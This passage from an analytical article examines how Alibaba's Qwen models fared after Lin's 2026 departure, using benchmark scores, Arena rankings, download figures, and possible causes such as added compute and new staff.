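Qwen3.8-Max achieved its August score partly by taking more steps. On a set of office tasks, it needed 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, according to The Decoder. Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 on those tasks but not Claude Opus 5. 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单* reported that it also took first place in Artificial Analysis' separate ranking for agents on 6 August, with 55.4 points to Kimi K3's 50.1. Alibaba then seems to have worked on reducing the cost. Stan relays its claim that Qwen4-Max cut the average price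 of a task in an internal test from $4.43 to $1.67.

The coding results Alibaba reported for Qwen4-Max were uneven. The model scored 75.7 on the DeepSWE test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but its 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

User votes on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, followed a similar course. IT之家 reported that Qwen3.8-Max entered the overall ranking in sixth place in early August, eight places above Kimi K3. IT之家 later reported that by the week of 16 to 22 November, Qwen3.8-Max had dropped to 26th, Kimi K3 was 22nd, and no Chinese model was in the top 20. Qwen4-Max had by then entered only the agent ranking, in 18th place.

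Qwen's small models remained strong. Willison (2026) noted on 17 August that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, and called it "truly astonishing".

None of this looks like a setback of six months to a year. Within about three months of Lin's exit, Alibaba had the highest-scoring Chinese model, which it hadn't had in January. But the investor's forecast depended on the group leaving, and most of it probably didn't. Dayiheng Liu, for example, stayed and ran much of the work. Any delay also has to be measured against what the team would have done had Lin stayed. Qwen might have been further ahead by June, or might not have slipped behind Kimi again.

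### The August 2026 download figures

In mid-August, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face had just published its own count of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far in 2026. That was almost five times the total for its nearest American competitor, Google, whose models had 418 million. Meta's had 227 million.

The articles differ on what the 3 billion downloads cover. Rai (2026) writes in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen accumulated them in the past six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint from China Daily, describes them as cumulative downloads from all platforms, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

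The cumulative reading is more plausible. Three billion in six months would be 500 million a month, while Hugging Face recorded about 270 million. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* had reported more than 1 billion downloads in January, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion brings the total to just over 3 billion. That leaves few downloads for ModelScope, so some of the figures must be rough. If the 3 billion is cumulative, TNW was comparing an all-time total with a count for one year when it presented the difference as an overstatement by Alibaba.

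Download counts are slow to reflect the quality of a developer's latest models. Even if the Qwen team had released nothing after March, the cumulative total would have kept rising as people downloaded older models. A count for a single year also includes those older models. For example, a company that built a translation tool on a small Qwen3 model in 2025 may download the same files again whenever it adds a server, and it has little reason to switch models while the tool works.

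The small Qwen3 models that dominated the download counts before March were of this kind. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* estimated that their advantage would take "year(s) to unwind". Popularity can also differ greatly from performance. In the January figures, Qwen led in downloads by a wide margin while its flagship trailed several Chinese rivals. Much of the August record therefore probably comes from models that Lin's team released before he left.

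### Separating the reorganization from everything else

The early releases are the least informative about Alibaba's new arrangements. Qwen3.6-Plus was in public use within four weeks of Lin's resignation, so his team must have done most of the work on it. Qwen3.7-Max may also have started from data and experiments that predate March. Even Qwen4 was already in training when Alibaba presented Liu as head of the language models in September.

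The team's computing power may also have changed. Alibaba's executives promised more resources at a meeting on 4 March but never said how much the team received. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters for each token, compared with 17 billion in the largest open Qwen3.5 model, so training it on the same amount of text would take more than five times as much computation. The earlier closed Max models were larger than the open ones, so the real increase was probably smaller, but it still suggests that the team got more chips. If so, the better models could have resulted from the staff's complaints at that meeting rather than from how the groups were arranged.

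New people also joined, most prominently Hao Zhou. His experience with reinforcement learning for agents matched the area where Qwen3.8-Max improved most, though he might have produced the same improvement under Lin.

Alibaba also changed the structure above the team in March, April and June, then clarified its leadership in September. The releases are too close together to match each to a particular change. Qwen3.8-Max, for instance, came out eight weeks after Token Foundry was formed, and its training may have begun under the Tongyi business unit or even Tongyi Lab.

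The models also do not show whether the plan Lin objected to works, because Liu reportedly ran both pretraining and post-training for at least part of the spring. Qwen's good results in June could therefore be due to the integrated team, the extra chips or the people who stayed.
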